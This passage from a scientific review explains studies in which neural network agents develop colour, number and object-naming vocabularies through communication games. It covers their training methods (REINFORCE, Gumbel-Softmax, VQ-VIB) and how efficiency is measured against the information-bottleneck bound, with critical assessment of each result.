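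*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) studies neural networks that learn to communicate, with an added incentive to imitate one another. Without that incentive, a population reached 95% success after about 400,000 interactions, although its members' preferred symbols only partly overlapped. Giving imitation more weight made the agents agree more but communicate less successfully. When each network was only a speaker or only a listener, imitation brought little extra agreement, and the paper concludes that agents need to play both roles. The infinite populations of Imel and colleagues also keep speakers and listeners apart, yet they reach shared vocabularies, perhaps because payoff determines which words their agents copy instead of competing with imitation as a separate goal.

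## Simulations of neural agents trained only on success in the game

Agents who imitate can copy a whole population, but two agents who develop a code by themselves learn only from the outcome of each round. The pair is therefore a stricter test of whether the need to be understood can produce an efficient vocabulary. Researchers usually build such agents from neural networks, general-purpose learning programs that engineers developed for other tasks. The reward depends only on how well the listener identifies what the speaker meant, with no penalty for a complex vocabulary. If the agents' vocabularies still stay simple, something other than the reward must keep them simple.

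### How two networks settle on words

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of simple calculations with adjustable settings called weights. In the colour games, the speaker network takes a chip's CIELAB coordinates and outputs a probability for each available word. The listener network takes the word and outputs a probability for each colour it could choose.

Both networks start with random weights, so the words mean nothing at first. If the speaker happens to send word 17 a little more often for reds than for other colours, a listener who responds to it with a red will succeed slightly more often than one who responds with a green. Training therefore pushes the listener towards red, which makes word 17 a better choice for reds, so the speaker learns to use it for them more often. Urn learners settle on signals through the same feedback, but they keep a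 separate urn for every state, while a network uses the same weights for every colour. A change that makes word 17 likelier for one red usually makes it likelier for similar reds too. This favours words that cover neighbouring colours, whatever the reward.

Engineers train most neural networks with backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, and then adjust the weights to reduce it. This doesn't work for a speaker that communicates by choosing a word, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the word, and therefore the listener's guess, unchanged. Occasionally the word changes, and the guess changes abruptly. The slope of the error is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to improve the speaker.

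One remedy is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The speaker draws a word at random according to its current probabilities. Training then makes that word more likely if the round went better than average, and less likely if it went worse:

change in weights = η (r − r̄) ∇ log q(w|c)

Here q(w|c) is the probability of sending word w for colour c, r is the reward, r̄ is the average reward so far, η is the step size, and ∇ is the slope with respect to each weight. Suppose a speaker with two words has a 0.4 probability of sending word A for some colour, sends it, and earns a reward of 0.9 against an average of 0.5. If η is 0.1 and training adjusts the two words' scores directly, the probability of A rises to about 0.41.

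Averaged over many rounds, REINFORCE raises a word's score in proportion to its advantage in reward multiplied by how often the speaker sends it. In the replicator equation, a word's growth rate depends only on its advantage. REINFORCE therefore resembles imitation, but it is slower to promote a good word that is still rare. It is also noisy because each update depends on one random draw. Researchers usually add a small bonus for spreading probability over many words, which keeps speakers exploring.

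The other common remedy is the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which replaces the word with a smooth blend of words during training. If p_i is the speaker's probability for word i, the share of word i in the blend is

y_i = exp[(g_i + log p_i)/τ] / Σ_j exp[(g_j + log p_j)/τ]

where each g_i is a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The noise is chosen so that word i has the highest total, g_i + log p_i, with probability exactly p_i. Picking the word with the highest total would therefore be the same as drawing a word at random. The temperature τ sets how closely the blend approximates that single word. If one of two words leads the other by 1 after the noise, it makes up more than 99.99% of the blend at τ = 0.1, 73% at τ = 1 and only 52% at τ = 10. A blend changes smoothly with the speaker's weights, so backpropagation works all the way from the listener's error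 back to the speaker. After training, the agents go back to single words.

*Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (2022) uses Gumbel-Softmax because it trains agents faster and more consistently, but acknowledges that REINFORCE makes more realistic assumptions about communication. A human speaker may find out whether the listener understood, but never learns how the listener's interpretation would have changed if the message had been a slightly different mixture of words.

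### Reconstructing a colour from a word

In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020), the speaker sees one of the 330 World Color Survey chips and sends one of 50 words, and the listener tries to pick the same chip from all 330. Both receive a reward that falls with the CIELAB distance between the two chips, by the same formula as in the imitation simulations, with a payoff precision of 0.001. For example, a guess 30 units off gives a reward of 0.41.

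In most of their runs, Kågebäck and colleagues had the speaker send its whole list of 50 probabilities, with random noise added to each, instead of drawing a word or using Gumbel-Softmax. The noise obscured small differences between the probabilities, so the speaker learned to put nearly all the probability on one word for each chip. The researchers then scored the vocabulary by each chip's most probable word. They also trained some agents on single drawn words, which took longer and produced colour maps that resembled human ones about as closely.

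The main experiment kept this channel noise constant and varied a second kind of noise by randomly shifting the colour of the chip before the speaker saw it. The variance of the shifts ranged from 1 to 512, with 25 runs at each of ten levels. More colour noise led to fewer words, and the vocabularies analysed had between 3 and 11 words. In a separate experiment, increasing the channel noise also reduced the number of words, steeply at first and then hardly at all. Kågebäck and colleagues suggest that noise acts similarly to the complexity term in the information bottleneck, because it makes fine distinctions not worth making.

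They did not measure distance from the information-bottleneck bound. They compared vocabularies with the same number of words by their average communication cost, treating all chips as equally common. They calculated the cost in two ways:

- In the first, it is the listener's expected surprise, the average of −log₂ p(c|w), where p(c|w) is the probability that an ideal Bayesian listener gives the true chip c on hearing word w.
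- In the second, the listener gives each chip a probability in proportion to its total similarity to the chips that usually have that word, and the cost is again −log₂ of the probability of the true chip.

The first cost has a serious weakness when each chip always gets the same word. The listener's surprise is then the logarithm of the number of chips that share the word, so a vocabulary that scattered each word's chips at random over the chart would score as well as one with compact categories of the same sizes. The second cost does favour compact categories. So does a further score called well-formedness, which rewards pairs of chips within a category that are closer than about 26 CIELAB units and penalises pairs that are further apart.

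The agents closely matched human languages with the same number of words on the second cost. Both did much better than random maps and somewhat worse than a computer that grouped the chips by their distances in CIELAB. The agents were also close to the best possible well-formedness. Kågebäck and colleagues left the harder comparison with rotated human vocabularies to future work.

The agents resembled human speakers less in where they put their categories. The researchers compared maps using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similarly two maps group pairs of chips and is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among vocabularies with six words, two human languages scored 0.53 on average, two pairs of agents 0.54, and a human language and a pair of agents 0.28. Maps that a computer made by grouping the chips directly scored 0.40 against human languages, and they were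 closer to human maps than the agents' maps were at every vocabulary size.

The clearest difference from human languages was that agents with few words did not separate light colours from dark ones, the first distinction in Berlin and Kay's order. The noise may explain this. It was equal on all three axes of CIELAB, and the chips vary least in lightness, so it obscures lightness first. The number of words rose steadily during training. As in human languages, new categories mostly split old ones, but they did not appear in the human order.

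### Number words

*Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson, 2021) shows that the same approach works for numbers. The speaker sees a number from 1 to 20 and has ten words available, though it need not use them all. The listener guesses a number. Each agent's network learns to predict the reward for every option, rather than learning by REINFORCE. To choose, the agent switches off a random 30% of the network's neurons and takes the option with the highest reward predicted by the rest. This randomness makes the agent try different options while its predictions are still uncertain.

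The researchers compared linear, inverse and exponential rewards, which give 0.95, 0.50 and 0.37 respectively for a guess that is off by one. They trained 6,000 pairs of agents with each reward, using a communicative need based on how often English number words appear in books, and then another 6,000 pairs for each of three other need distributions. They measured complexity by the number of words and information loss by the listener's expected surprise.

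If each number always has the same word, this cost equals the entropy of the numbers minus the entropy of the words. With a fixed set of words, the system with the lowest cost uses them as evenly as possible. Small numbers come up far more often than large ones, so an efficient system gives each of the smallest numbers its own word and uses one more word for the rest, as languages with words for *one*, *two*, *three* and *many* do. The agents group neighbouring numbers because the reward for near misses encourages it, since the cost does not depend on whether numbers that share a word are neighbours.

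The agents' systems were near-optimal under all the rewards and needs, and the agents tended to use fewer words when the need favoured small numbers more strongly. Their systems somewhat resembled human ones but were slightly less precise for small numbers, especially under the linear reward, which barely penalises small mistakes. Some agents also developed approximate words, like *a few*, whose range widens as the numbers grow. Under two of the rewards, the best-fitting rate of widening was similar to the one psychologists have measured in speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with approximate number words.

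Carlsson and colleagues left out recursive numeral systems, which build large numbers out of smaller ones. Carlsson's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), leaves open how agents could get from a handful of number words to such a system, and suggests that an answer would probably require combining reinforcement learning with symbolic methods. *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems* (2026) has since applied reinforcement learning to recursive systems.

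### Telling two colours apart

Chaabouni and colleagues scored their agents against the information-bottleneck bound. In their game, the speaker sees a target chip and sends one of 1,024 words. The listener sees the word and two chips, the target and a distractor, and must pick out the target. The speaker never sees the distractor, so it cannot choose a word to fit the pair. Since there are more words than chips, the speaker could give every chip its own name, which would bring complexity to 8.4 bits.

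The researchers set the difficulty by requiring a minimum distance between target and distractor, defined as a percentile of the distances between all pairs of chips. At the 50th percentile, for example, the distractor is at least the median distance from the target. They used seven levels, from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The agents failed to learn below this range, and some targets had no distractor far enough away above it.

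A small example shows how difficulty affects the number of words needed. With twelve equally common hues in a ring and three words that each cover four neighbouring hues, complexity is 1.58 bits. If the distractor is always at least four steps from the target, the two never share a word, and the listener always succeeds. If the distractor can be as close as two steps, they share a word one time in six, the listener has to guess, and success falls to 92%. Six words covering two hues each would restore perfect success but raise complexity by one bit, to 2.58 bits.

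With 20 random starts at each level, 60 of the 140 runs succeeded, meaning the agents guessed correctly at least 95% of the time after training. The researchers then drew 25 words from each speaker for each chip, about the number of people whose responses went into each WCS score, and plotted the resulting vocabularies with the human ones. The successful agents' vocabularies lay close to the bound, with a complexity between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, almost the same range as the WCS languages. Their inefficiency, measured by the straight-line distance Inef, was also within the human range. The results held when some colours came up more often than others.

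Harder games led to more complex vocabularies, as the researchers had expected. They had proposed that communities differ in how finely they need to tell colours apart, and that industrial societies need finer distinctions because they have many manufactured goods. But complexity rose only gradually with difficulty, and it did not differ significantly between any two levels. Difficulty could therefore explain some of the variation among vocabularies, but not why they all stayed so simple.

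One possible reason is that the agents did not need anything more complex. To check this, Chaabouni and colleagues built vocabularies with fuzzy clustering, which groups chips by distance and lets a chip belong partly to several groups. They paired each vocabulary with an ideal Bayesian listener and looked for the simplest vocabulary that always succeeded.

| Minimum distance (percentile) | Complexity of the simplest clustering code with 100% success | Complexity of the agents' most successful code | Success of that code |
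|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.39 | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| 30 | 4.34 | 2.28 | 97.0% |
| 40 | 4.01 | 2.23 | 95.8% |
| 50 | 3.75 | 2.68 | 98.8% |
| 60 | 3.44 | 2.17 | 97.0% |
| 70 | 3.39 | 2.30 | 97.6% |
| 80 | 3.12 | 2.24 | 98.8% |

The agents had more than enough words for a perfect code, but they settled on simpler codes that sometimes failed. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that a lack of pressure for finer distinctions cannot explain the low complexity. But comparing these codes with perfect ones is not quite fair, because their success rates differ. As the ring of hues shows, removing the last few errors can add a lot of complexity to any sensible vocabulary, and the agents gain little from it. A fairer comparison for the agents at the 50th percentile would be the simplest clustering code that also succeeds 98.8% of the time, which might be about as simple as theirs.

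None of the agents' vocabularies had only two words, and two-word systems are also extremely rare in human languages. Even when the researchers changed the game so that two words were enough for perfect success, the agents ended up with at least three. The researchers could not explain this pattern.

### Discreteness as the bottleneck

Chaabouni and colleagues proposed that the agents' vocabularies stayed simple, even though nothing penalised complexity, because words are discrete. A speaker sends either one word or another, with nothing in between, and this limits how much two agents can manage to convey.

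The idea came from *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), which used artificial tasks. In one game, the speaker saw a number between 0 and 255, which takes eight bits to specify. The listener was given some of the bits and had to produce the whole number from those and a single word from the speaker. If the listener had five bits, the speaker needed to send only three, but it could have sent all eight because it had 1,024 words. In successful runs, the words carried little more information than the listener lacked. A second game, in which the agents classified pairs of handwritten digits, gave the same result.

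Two details of that study suggest that the simplicity comes from the difficulty of agreeing on words. First, when the listener already knew the whole number, the speaker's words still carried a good deal of information, which the listener ignored. The speaker used simpler words only when the two agents had to coordinate. Second, the amount of information in the words moved towards the minimum during training, whether it started too low or too high. Some agents began with a more complex code and gave it up, so they were not simply failing to discover complex codes.

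Kharitonov and colleagues also found that lower Gumbel-Softmax temperatures, which make messages more word-like, brought the information in the messages closer to the minimum. In a further test, they gave the digit pictures random labels, so the agents could succeed only by memorising each picture's label, which requires sending a lot of information. At a temperature of 10, the agents reached 80% accuracy on the training pictures. At a temperature of 1, they were still well below 20% after the same amount of training.

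Chaabouni and colleagues ran the same kind of test with colours. They fixed the difficulty at the 50th percentile and trained agents with REINFORCE, which uses single words throughout, and with Gumbel-Softmax at temperatures of 1, 5 and 10. REINFORCE produced the simplest vocabularies. With Gumbel-Softmax, complexity rose with temperature, beyond the range of human languages, and at τ = 10 the vocabularies were also clearly less efficient. The exploration bonus in REINFORCE should, if anything, make a vocabulary more complex, so it cannot explain why REINFORCE produced the simplest ones.

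Chaabouni and colleagues then varied the size of the networks to test whether the agents' vocabularies were simple because the networks lacked the capacity for more complex ones. Listener size made no significant difference. Larger speakers developed simpler vocabularies, but only when the channel was discrete. The researchers interpret this to mean that sending information through words is hard, and that a more capable speaker uses its extra capacity to succeed while sending less information.

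The researchers conclude that efficient colour words may be a general property of discrete communication and do not require any limits specific to human biology, such as a wish to save effort. That is plausible for effort and memory, but it does not hold for eyesight. The networks received colours as coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception, and the researchers also used CIELAB to choose the distractors and score the vocabularies.

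### Reasons for doubt

The test of discreteness is a real experiment, since the researchers changed one thing and complexity changed with it. But they analysed only runs with at least 95% success, and this filter may have helped make the vocabularies look efficient. In the ring of hues, with the distractor at least two steps away, three words for neighbouring hues succeed 92% of the time. Three words that each cover every third hue have the same complexity but succeed 83% of the time. A threshold of 90% would keep the efficient vocabulary and discard the inefficient one. It would also discard agents that ended up with a single word, so the lower end of the range of complexity is weak evidence of what reward training produces on its own.

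The filter also affects the comparison between training methods. Training was harder when the channel was more discrete, so the researchers launched 180 runs with REINFORCE, compared with 60 at each temperature, to get enough successes. They attribute the failures to a stronger pressure towards simplicity. The noisy updates of REINFORCE could also cause failures, in which case an effect that seems to come from a bottleneck would partly come from a poor training method. Comparisons between temperatures are more reliable because the training method stays the same.

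The loss of efficiency at τ = 10 may also have arisen because the agents learned to communicate in blends of words, but the researchers scored them on single words. A run counted as successful if the speaker's most likely word worked, whereas the efficiency score came from 25 words drawn at random. A speaker whose second and third choices were poor could count as successful and still get a low efficiency score.

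A discrete channel does not always keep vocabularies simple. In their 2023 colour study, Carlsson and colleagues repeated Kågebäck and colleagues' game, in which the listener has to find the right chip among all 330. They trained agents with REINFORCE to communicate in single words and scored them against the information-bottleneck bound. Some of the agents' vocabularies were much more complex than that of any WCS language. So discreteness may lower complexity but not be enough to bring it into the human range.

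The two games probably gave such different results because they reward precision differently. A listener who has to choose between two fairly distant colours gains little once the words are roughly right, but a listener who has to reconstruct the colour benefits from every improvement, which favours adding words. This fits the imitation simulations, in which the payoff precision determined where on the bound a population settled. On this view, the agents of Chaabouni and colleagues ended up in the human range partly because their game required about as much precision as human communication about colour, though nobody has independently shown that the two levels of precision match.

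Carlsson's thesis argues that reinforcement learning is itself biased towards simplicity, because two agents have to reach the same code and simple codes are easier to reach. The 2023 result shows that this bias can be too weak to keep agents in the human range.

Agents with efficient vocabularies do not necessarily categorize things as people do. Chaabouni and colleagues found that their agents' categories tend to be convex, as human ones are, but acknowledge that these categories differ somewhat from typical human ones. This is unsurprising, since many random vocabularies are also efficient without resembling any known language.

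### More than one listener

In all these experiments, each speaker had a single listener. A pair can settle on habits that no one else would understand, while human speakers must be understood by many people. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, studied how much this matters. They first trained agents on the colour words that English speakers had used in a similar game, then let them play for reward. The speaker saw the target and two distractors, so it could adapt its word to the alternatives.

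With one listener, success rose from 87% to 94%, but the agents' English vocabulary got worse. The average convexity of its words, measured by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's ratio, fell from 0.60 before the agents played for reward to 0.24 afterwards. The English data scored 0.32. Convexity was higher for speakers who met more listeners, at 0.28 with 5 listeners and 0.31 with 30. Combining 30 listeners with extra practice on rare words beforehand gave the most human-like results overall and raised convexity to 0.37.

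More listeners did not bring the agents closer to English in every respect. Without the extra practice, the agents' typical colour for a word was on average 10 CIELAB units from the English one before they played for reward, 40 after playing with one listener and 49 after playing with 30. The speaker met its listeners one after another and the total amount of play stayed the same, so each of the 30 listeners had very little practice. Zhang and colleagues did not score the vocabularies against the bound, so their study does not show whether having more listeners makes a vocabulary more efficient.

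The scattered categories may be partly due to the speaker seeing the distractors. A speaker who can see the alternatives may call a bluish chip *green* because it is the greenest of the three, which would stretch the word over colours it wouldn't normally cover. Carlsson describes a related effect in agents that reason about each other's choices in context. Agents that reasoned more deeply developed vocabularies that were less complex and less accurate when judged without context, but they conveyed more in actual use. Context can therefore make up for a simple vocabulary. In the work of Chaabouni and colleagues, the speakers never saw the distractor, so the simplicity of their vocabularies must have another source. Human speakers usually have context, which may be partly why their vocabularies are simple.

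## Simulations that add a complexity penalty to training

Agents trained only on success develop vocabularies of roughly human complexity in some games and much more complex ones in others. *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to control this complexity. Agents still earn a reward for success, but training also favours accuracy and penalises complexity. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) tried the method on colours, photographs and navigation in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*.

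### Useful words and accurate words

The vocabulary that earns the most reward can differ from the most accurate one, as in the four-state world. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a passenger who has two words for keeping an inattentive driver going straight. The driver succeeds if the angle of the steering wheel stays within a certain range. The most useful code has one word, "straight", for angles inside the range and another, "veering", for all the others. The most accurate code divides the circle of possible angles into two equal halves, regardless of where the acceptable range lies.

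Suppose all angles are equally likely, the passenger sees them exactly, and a tenth of the circle counts as straight. The words "straight" and "veering" then carry 0.47 bits about the angle, while two words that each cover half the circle carry 1 bit. If only a hundredth of the circle counts as straight, "straight" and "veering" carry just 0.08 bits, although they still give the driver all the information the task requires.

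The halves are poorly suited to this task. If one half contains the whole acceptable range, the word for that half raises the chance that the car is going straight only from 10% to 20%. If the dividing line runs through the middle of the range, the chance is 10% after either word, so the driver learns nothing about whether the car is going straight. The accuracy is 1 bit in both cases. But a driver who has to correct to the left or the right could learn which from a suitable pair of halves, and would have to guess after hearing "veering".

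Tucker and colleagues therefore train agents to maximise a weighted sum of three terms:

λ_U E[U(x,y)] − λ_I E[D[m‖m̂]] − λ_C I(M;W)

U(x,y) is the reward, or utility, when the state is x and the listener takes action y. The middle term is the average gap between the speaker's belief m and the listener's reconstruction of it, m̂. Narrowing this gap is the same as raising accuracy, which the paper calls informativeness. The last term is complexity. The three weights λ_U, λ_I and λ_C are set by hand.

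A speaker trained only to minimize complexity does best by saying nothing, one trained only for accuracy should describe everything in full detail, and one trained only for reward needs words that help only with the task. When λ_U is zero, the sum reduces to the information-bottleneck trade-off, with β equal to λ_I/λ_C.

### How the method works

Tucker and colleagues call their method the vector-quantised variational information bottleneck, or VQ-VIB. It combines two earlier techniques, one that limits how much information a neural network passes on and one that makes a network communicate through a fixed list of symbols. One round goes as follows:

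1. The speaker's network takes the meaning, such as a colour, and outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve in an abstract space.
2. The speaker draws a random point z from that bell curve.
3. The speaker finds the point nearest to z in a stored list, the codebook, and sends it as the word. The network learns the positions of the codebook points during training.
4. A decoder network turns the word into an estimate of what the speaker saw.
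5. The listener chooses an action on the basis of this estimate and of anything it can see for itself.

Because the embedding in step 2 is stochastic, a speaker who sees the same colour twice may send different words, most often when z falls near the border between two codebook points. In a second version of the method, the network places z without randomness, then chooses a codebook point ζ with probability proportional to exp(−‖z − ζ‖²). Carlsson and colleagues used the same kind of formula to generate their efficient random colour vocabularies, but here the network learns where to place z and the codebook points.

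Calculating complexity exactly is impractical with thousands of photographs, so the method penalises a quantity that complexity can never exceed:

I(M;W) ≤ I(M;Z) ≤ E[D[q(z|m)‖r(z)]]

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality again, since the word depends on the meaning only through z. For the second, I(M;Z) is the average divergence between q(z|m), the distribution of points for one meaning, and q(z), the distribution for all meanings together. Finding q(z) would require averaging over every possible meaning, so the method replaces it with a fixed distribution r(z), a standard bell curve around the origin. This adds D[q(z)‖r(z)], which is never negative, so the result can overstate complexity but not understate it. Bounds obtained by substituting a convenient distribution for the true one are called variational.

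Suppose two equally common meanings have bell curves centred at 2 and −2 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a codebook point at each centre. The speaker almost never sends the wrong word, so complexity is almost exactly 1 bit, but the bound is 3.34 bits. If the centres and codebook points move in to 1 and −1, the bound falls to 1.18 bits. The curves now overlap slightly, so the speaker sends the other word 2.3% of the time and complexity is 0.84 bits. Raising λ_C therefore moves the meanings closer together, so the speaker mixes up their words more often until the words finally merge, although the codebook stays the same size.

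Training also replaces the accuracy term with the average squared distance between what the speaker saw and what the decoder produced, which is easier to calculate, and minimises that instead. If the speaker's belief is a bell curve of fixed width around the true state, the gap between belief and reconstruction is at most half this average plus a constant.

Choosing the nearest codebook point blocks backpropagation, just as choosing a word does. The main runs on colour and photographs avoid this with a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradients as if the speaker had sent z itself. Other terms in the training objective pull the codebook points and the values of z towards each other. A small final term penalises the entropy of the words. At a given complexity, this favours speakers who use fewer interchangeable words, and Tucker and colleagues report that it biased the agents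 towards more human-like naming.

### Colour words

As in Chaabouni and colleagues' colour game, the listener has to pick the speaker's chip from a pair, but here the speaker sees the chip with perceptual noise. Tucker and colleagues took the communicative need and the noise from the 2018 study of human languages, so the agents' scores can be compared with those of real vocabularies. They trained the agents for 40 rounds with λ_U and λ_I at 1, and by then the agents had settled on a successful code. They then raised λ_C in small, equal steps over another 50 rounds.

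As the penalty rose, words merged and the agents' vocabularies moved along the bound, covering the full range of complexity found in the survey. The simplest vocabulary had five words, in a pattern similar to that of Ifugao, a language of the Philippines. The most complex resembled that of Chiquitano, spoken in Bolivia.

The table compares these agents with agents trained on reward alone. "One-hot" agents have separate symbols with no position in any space, so every word is as different as possible from every other. VQ-VAE agents have a codebook but no randomness. The gNID column gives the average distance between each human language and the most similar artificial vocabulary.

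| Vocabularies | Study | gNID to human languages | Efficiency loss ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, with all three terms | 2025 | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| One-hot, reward only | 2025 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| VQ-VAE, reward only | 2025 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| VQ-VIB, with all three terms | 2022 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot, with all three terms | 2022 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB, reward only | 2022 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Optimal vocabularies | both | 0.18 | 0 |

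Human languages have an average efficiency loss of 0.18 by the same measure, so all the agents, even those trained on reward alone, are closer to the bound. The added terms are therefore not needed to get agents near the bound in this game. They mainly affect how closely the agents' vocabularies resemble human ones. Agents trained on reward alone developed a narrow range of vocabularies that did not cover the variety of human ones, and the 2025 study could vary their complexity only by fixing different codebook sizes in advance.

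The 2022 runs also help to separate the effect of the training terms from that of the codebook. One-hot agents trained with the same three terms resembled human languages as closely as VQ-VIB agents did, while VQ-VIB agents trained on reward alone did not. The codebook did help VQ-VIB agents succeed more often than one-hot agents at the same complexity, and give similar colours similar signals. In a short precursor, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), the distance between two signals accounted for 97% of the variation in the distance between the colours they named, against 76% for one-hot agents.

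The agents' vocabularies appear closer to human ones than the optimal vocabularies do (0.15 against 0.18), but this is weak evidence that reward makes vocabularies more human-like. Each language was compared with the vocabulary that matched it best in the agents' long sweep. The 0.18 equals the figure from the 2018 study, which compared each language only with the optimal vocabulary at its best-fitting β, even if another optimal vocabulary resembled it more. If the 0.18 comes from that study, the comparison favours the agents. The gap is also small next to the standard deviation of 0.10 reported for the optimal vocabularies.

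### Names for photographs

Researchers can calculate the bound directly for 330 colour chips but not for photographs, where agents may also encounter things they have never seen. Tucker and colleagues studied this setting using ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs, each named by about 36 English speakers. Most people might call the animal in one picture a "bird", while some call it a "duck".

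They listed the most common name for each picture, 442 names in all, and trained the agents only on pictures with a random fifth of those names. They tested the agents on pictures that nobody had given any of the training names, so an agent might learn on dogs and horses and then have to communicate about sheep. In training, the listener chose between two pictures with different most common names. One word per name was enough to win every round, but describing each picture accurately would take many more words.

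Tucker and colleagues kept λ_U at 1 and λ_C at 0.01 and varied λ_I, the weight on accuracy. Agents did better on the new kinds of picture as λ_I increased, although some designs stopped improving at high weights. Different designs with equally accurate vocabularies tended to do about equally well, so accuracy seems to matter more than the form of the words. In a harder test, the listener had to choose among 32 pictures, where guessing succeeds 3% of the time. VQ-VIB agents whose messages combined four codebook entries succeeded about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as one-hot agents.

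A map of the signals suggests why. The signal for a picture of a sheep lay near those for dogs and horses, so the listener could use what it had learned about similar animals. Tucker and colleagues compare this to young children who apply a familiar word to a new object.

More accuracy did not always bring the agents closer to English. The researchers compared the agents' signals with GloVe, a set of word vectors in which English words with similar uses lie close together. They tested the match in two ways:

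- They fitted a simple linear translation between the signals and the GloVe vectors, then had a simulated English speaker name pictures for a trained listener through this translation. Success rose with the agents' accuracy until it reached the accuracy of English names, and then levelled off.
- They took 100 pictures and checked whether pairs that were far apart in the agents' signals were also far apart in GloVe. The correlation for VQ-VIB agents rose with accuracy, peaked where their accuracy matched that of English names, and then fell.

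The decline beyond the peak is the main evidence from photographs that a limit on complexity makes communication more human-like. This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the weight on accuracy and kept the complexity penalty fixed. Beyond the peak, the agents were making finer distinctions than English speakers make with a single word. A stronger penalty should remove some of those distinctions, but that is an inference from the training objective. The one-hot agents had no complexity penalty in this experiment, because with λ_C at 0.01 they never did better than guessing.

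### Directions to a target

The third experiment used a simulated two-dimensional world in which the speaker sees a target and the listener sees only its own position. The speaker sends one signal at the start, the listener moves, and both lose reward in proportion to the listener's distance from the target.

With a small, fixed complexity penalty, agents learned faster and received more reward when training gave more weight to accuracy. This is probably because the listener moves almost at random at first, so the reward hardly depends on what the speaker sends. The decoder's error gives the speaker useful feedback before the listener has learned to act on the messages.

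In a second run, Tucker and colleagues trained the agents for 5,000 episodes and then raised λ_C over another 10,000. The agents divided the map into fewer, larger regions, and the listener ended further from the target on average. The researchers compare this to saying "north" instead of giving GPS coordinates. At any given complexity, VQ-VIB agents earned more than agents using other discrete signals, and almost as much as agents who could send unrestricted numbers.

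The navigation task extends the method beyond naming, but it hardly separates reward from accuracy. The reward depends on how far the listener ends up from the target, and the accuracy term depends on how far the reconstructed position is from it. The same vocabularies therefore do well on both, unlike the passenger's two codes.

### A shared vocabulary from use in context

People learn and use words in particular situations, but the meanings carry over to new ones. "Player" can refer to a batter, a catcher or a guitarist, depending on who else is in view. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) asked how such a shared vocabulary could emerge from conversations that each take place in a particular context.

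The researchers used ManyNames again but drew the two objects in each round from the same photograph. A program detected the other objects in the picture and picked the one that looked most like the named object, so the agents might have to tell a batter from another baseball player. Both agents saw both objects, but only the speaker knew which was the target. After training, the researchers showed the speaker the target alone and compared the names it produced with the ones English speakers had given.

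Gualdoni and colleagues trained 270 pairs of agents with many combinations of weights that added up to 1. They measured the difference from English with the older score, normalised information distance (NID). The table compares the combination that best matched English with the three extremes.

| Training weights | NID from English | Difference from English in number of words | Success in context |
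|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.84 | 559 | 95% |
| Accuracy only | 0.60 | 1,687 | 83% |
| Complexity only | 0.99 | 381 | 58% |
| Reward 0.005, accuracy 0.98, complexity 0.015 | 0.55 | 22 | 72% |

Agents trained on reward alone told the two objects apart very well, but their words meant little outside that context. A speaker who only has to distinguish a batter from a catcher can use any difference between them, and nothing makes the same word apply to batters in other contexts. Agents trained on accuracy alone used well over a thousand more words than English speakers. A small complexity penalty removed most of that excess.

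The best-matching agents succeeded less often in context than agents trained on reward or accuracy alone. Gualdoni and colleagues point out that people also sometimes fail at such tasks when they are limited to single words. Unlike the agents, people can add a phrase such as "the one on the left".

It is less clear whether reward contributed to the match. Isolating the effect of a reward weight of 0.005 would take a comparison with agents trained on accuracy and complexity together, without reward, and the three extremes do not provide one. The weights also multiply quantities measured on different scales, so a weight of 0.98 does not mean that accuracy supplied 98% of the pressure.

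An NID of 0.55 is a moderate match. The NID improved to 0.45 for objects typical of their category, and the agents seem to have invented extra words for atypical ones. Gualdoni and colleagues chose the best weights by comparing the results with English, the only language they tested, so different weights might suit another language. The agents' vision also came from a network that other researchers had trained on labelled photographs, which could have passed on some human categories. Gualdoni and colleagues think this influence was negligible, since the labels were coarse and most of their agents did not become human-like. Tucker and colleagues' photograph experiment also used a pretrained network of this kind.

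### How much the training builds in

The most serious objection to these studies as an account of human language is that the researchers trained the agents to be efficient. Apart from the reward, the training objective is the information-bottleneck trade-off. Raising λ_C while keeping λ_I fixed lowers the ratio λ_I/λ_C, much as Zaslavsky and colleagues lowered β step by step to calculate the bound. The agents' sweep through the human range is therefore close to the same calculation, done by neural networks playing a game. The results show that interacting agents can come close to the bound, but they cannot explain why human languages do.

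The result is still not trivial, because the trade-off has many poor solutions in which a search can get stuck, and the networks work with approximate bounds instead of the true quantities. Resemblance to human languages is not one of the three terms, so the low gNID scores are more informative than the low efficiency losses. But human data entered the colour game by other routes. The communicative need came from the naming data, CIELAB reflects human vision, and the researchers knew that the entropy term pushed the agents towards human-like naming. In the 2018 study, replacing the inferred need with a uniform one more than doubled the optimal vocabularies' distance from human languages, and the agents might be equally sensitive to the choice of need.

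An explanation of real languages would also have to account for where the pressures come from. In the simulations, training compares what the speaker saw with what the decoder reconstructed, which real speakers cannot do. Speakers can often see whether a listener did the right thing, but Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how people could estimate accuracy without access to other people's minds.

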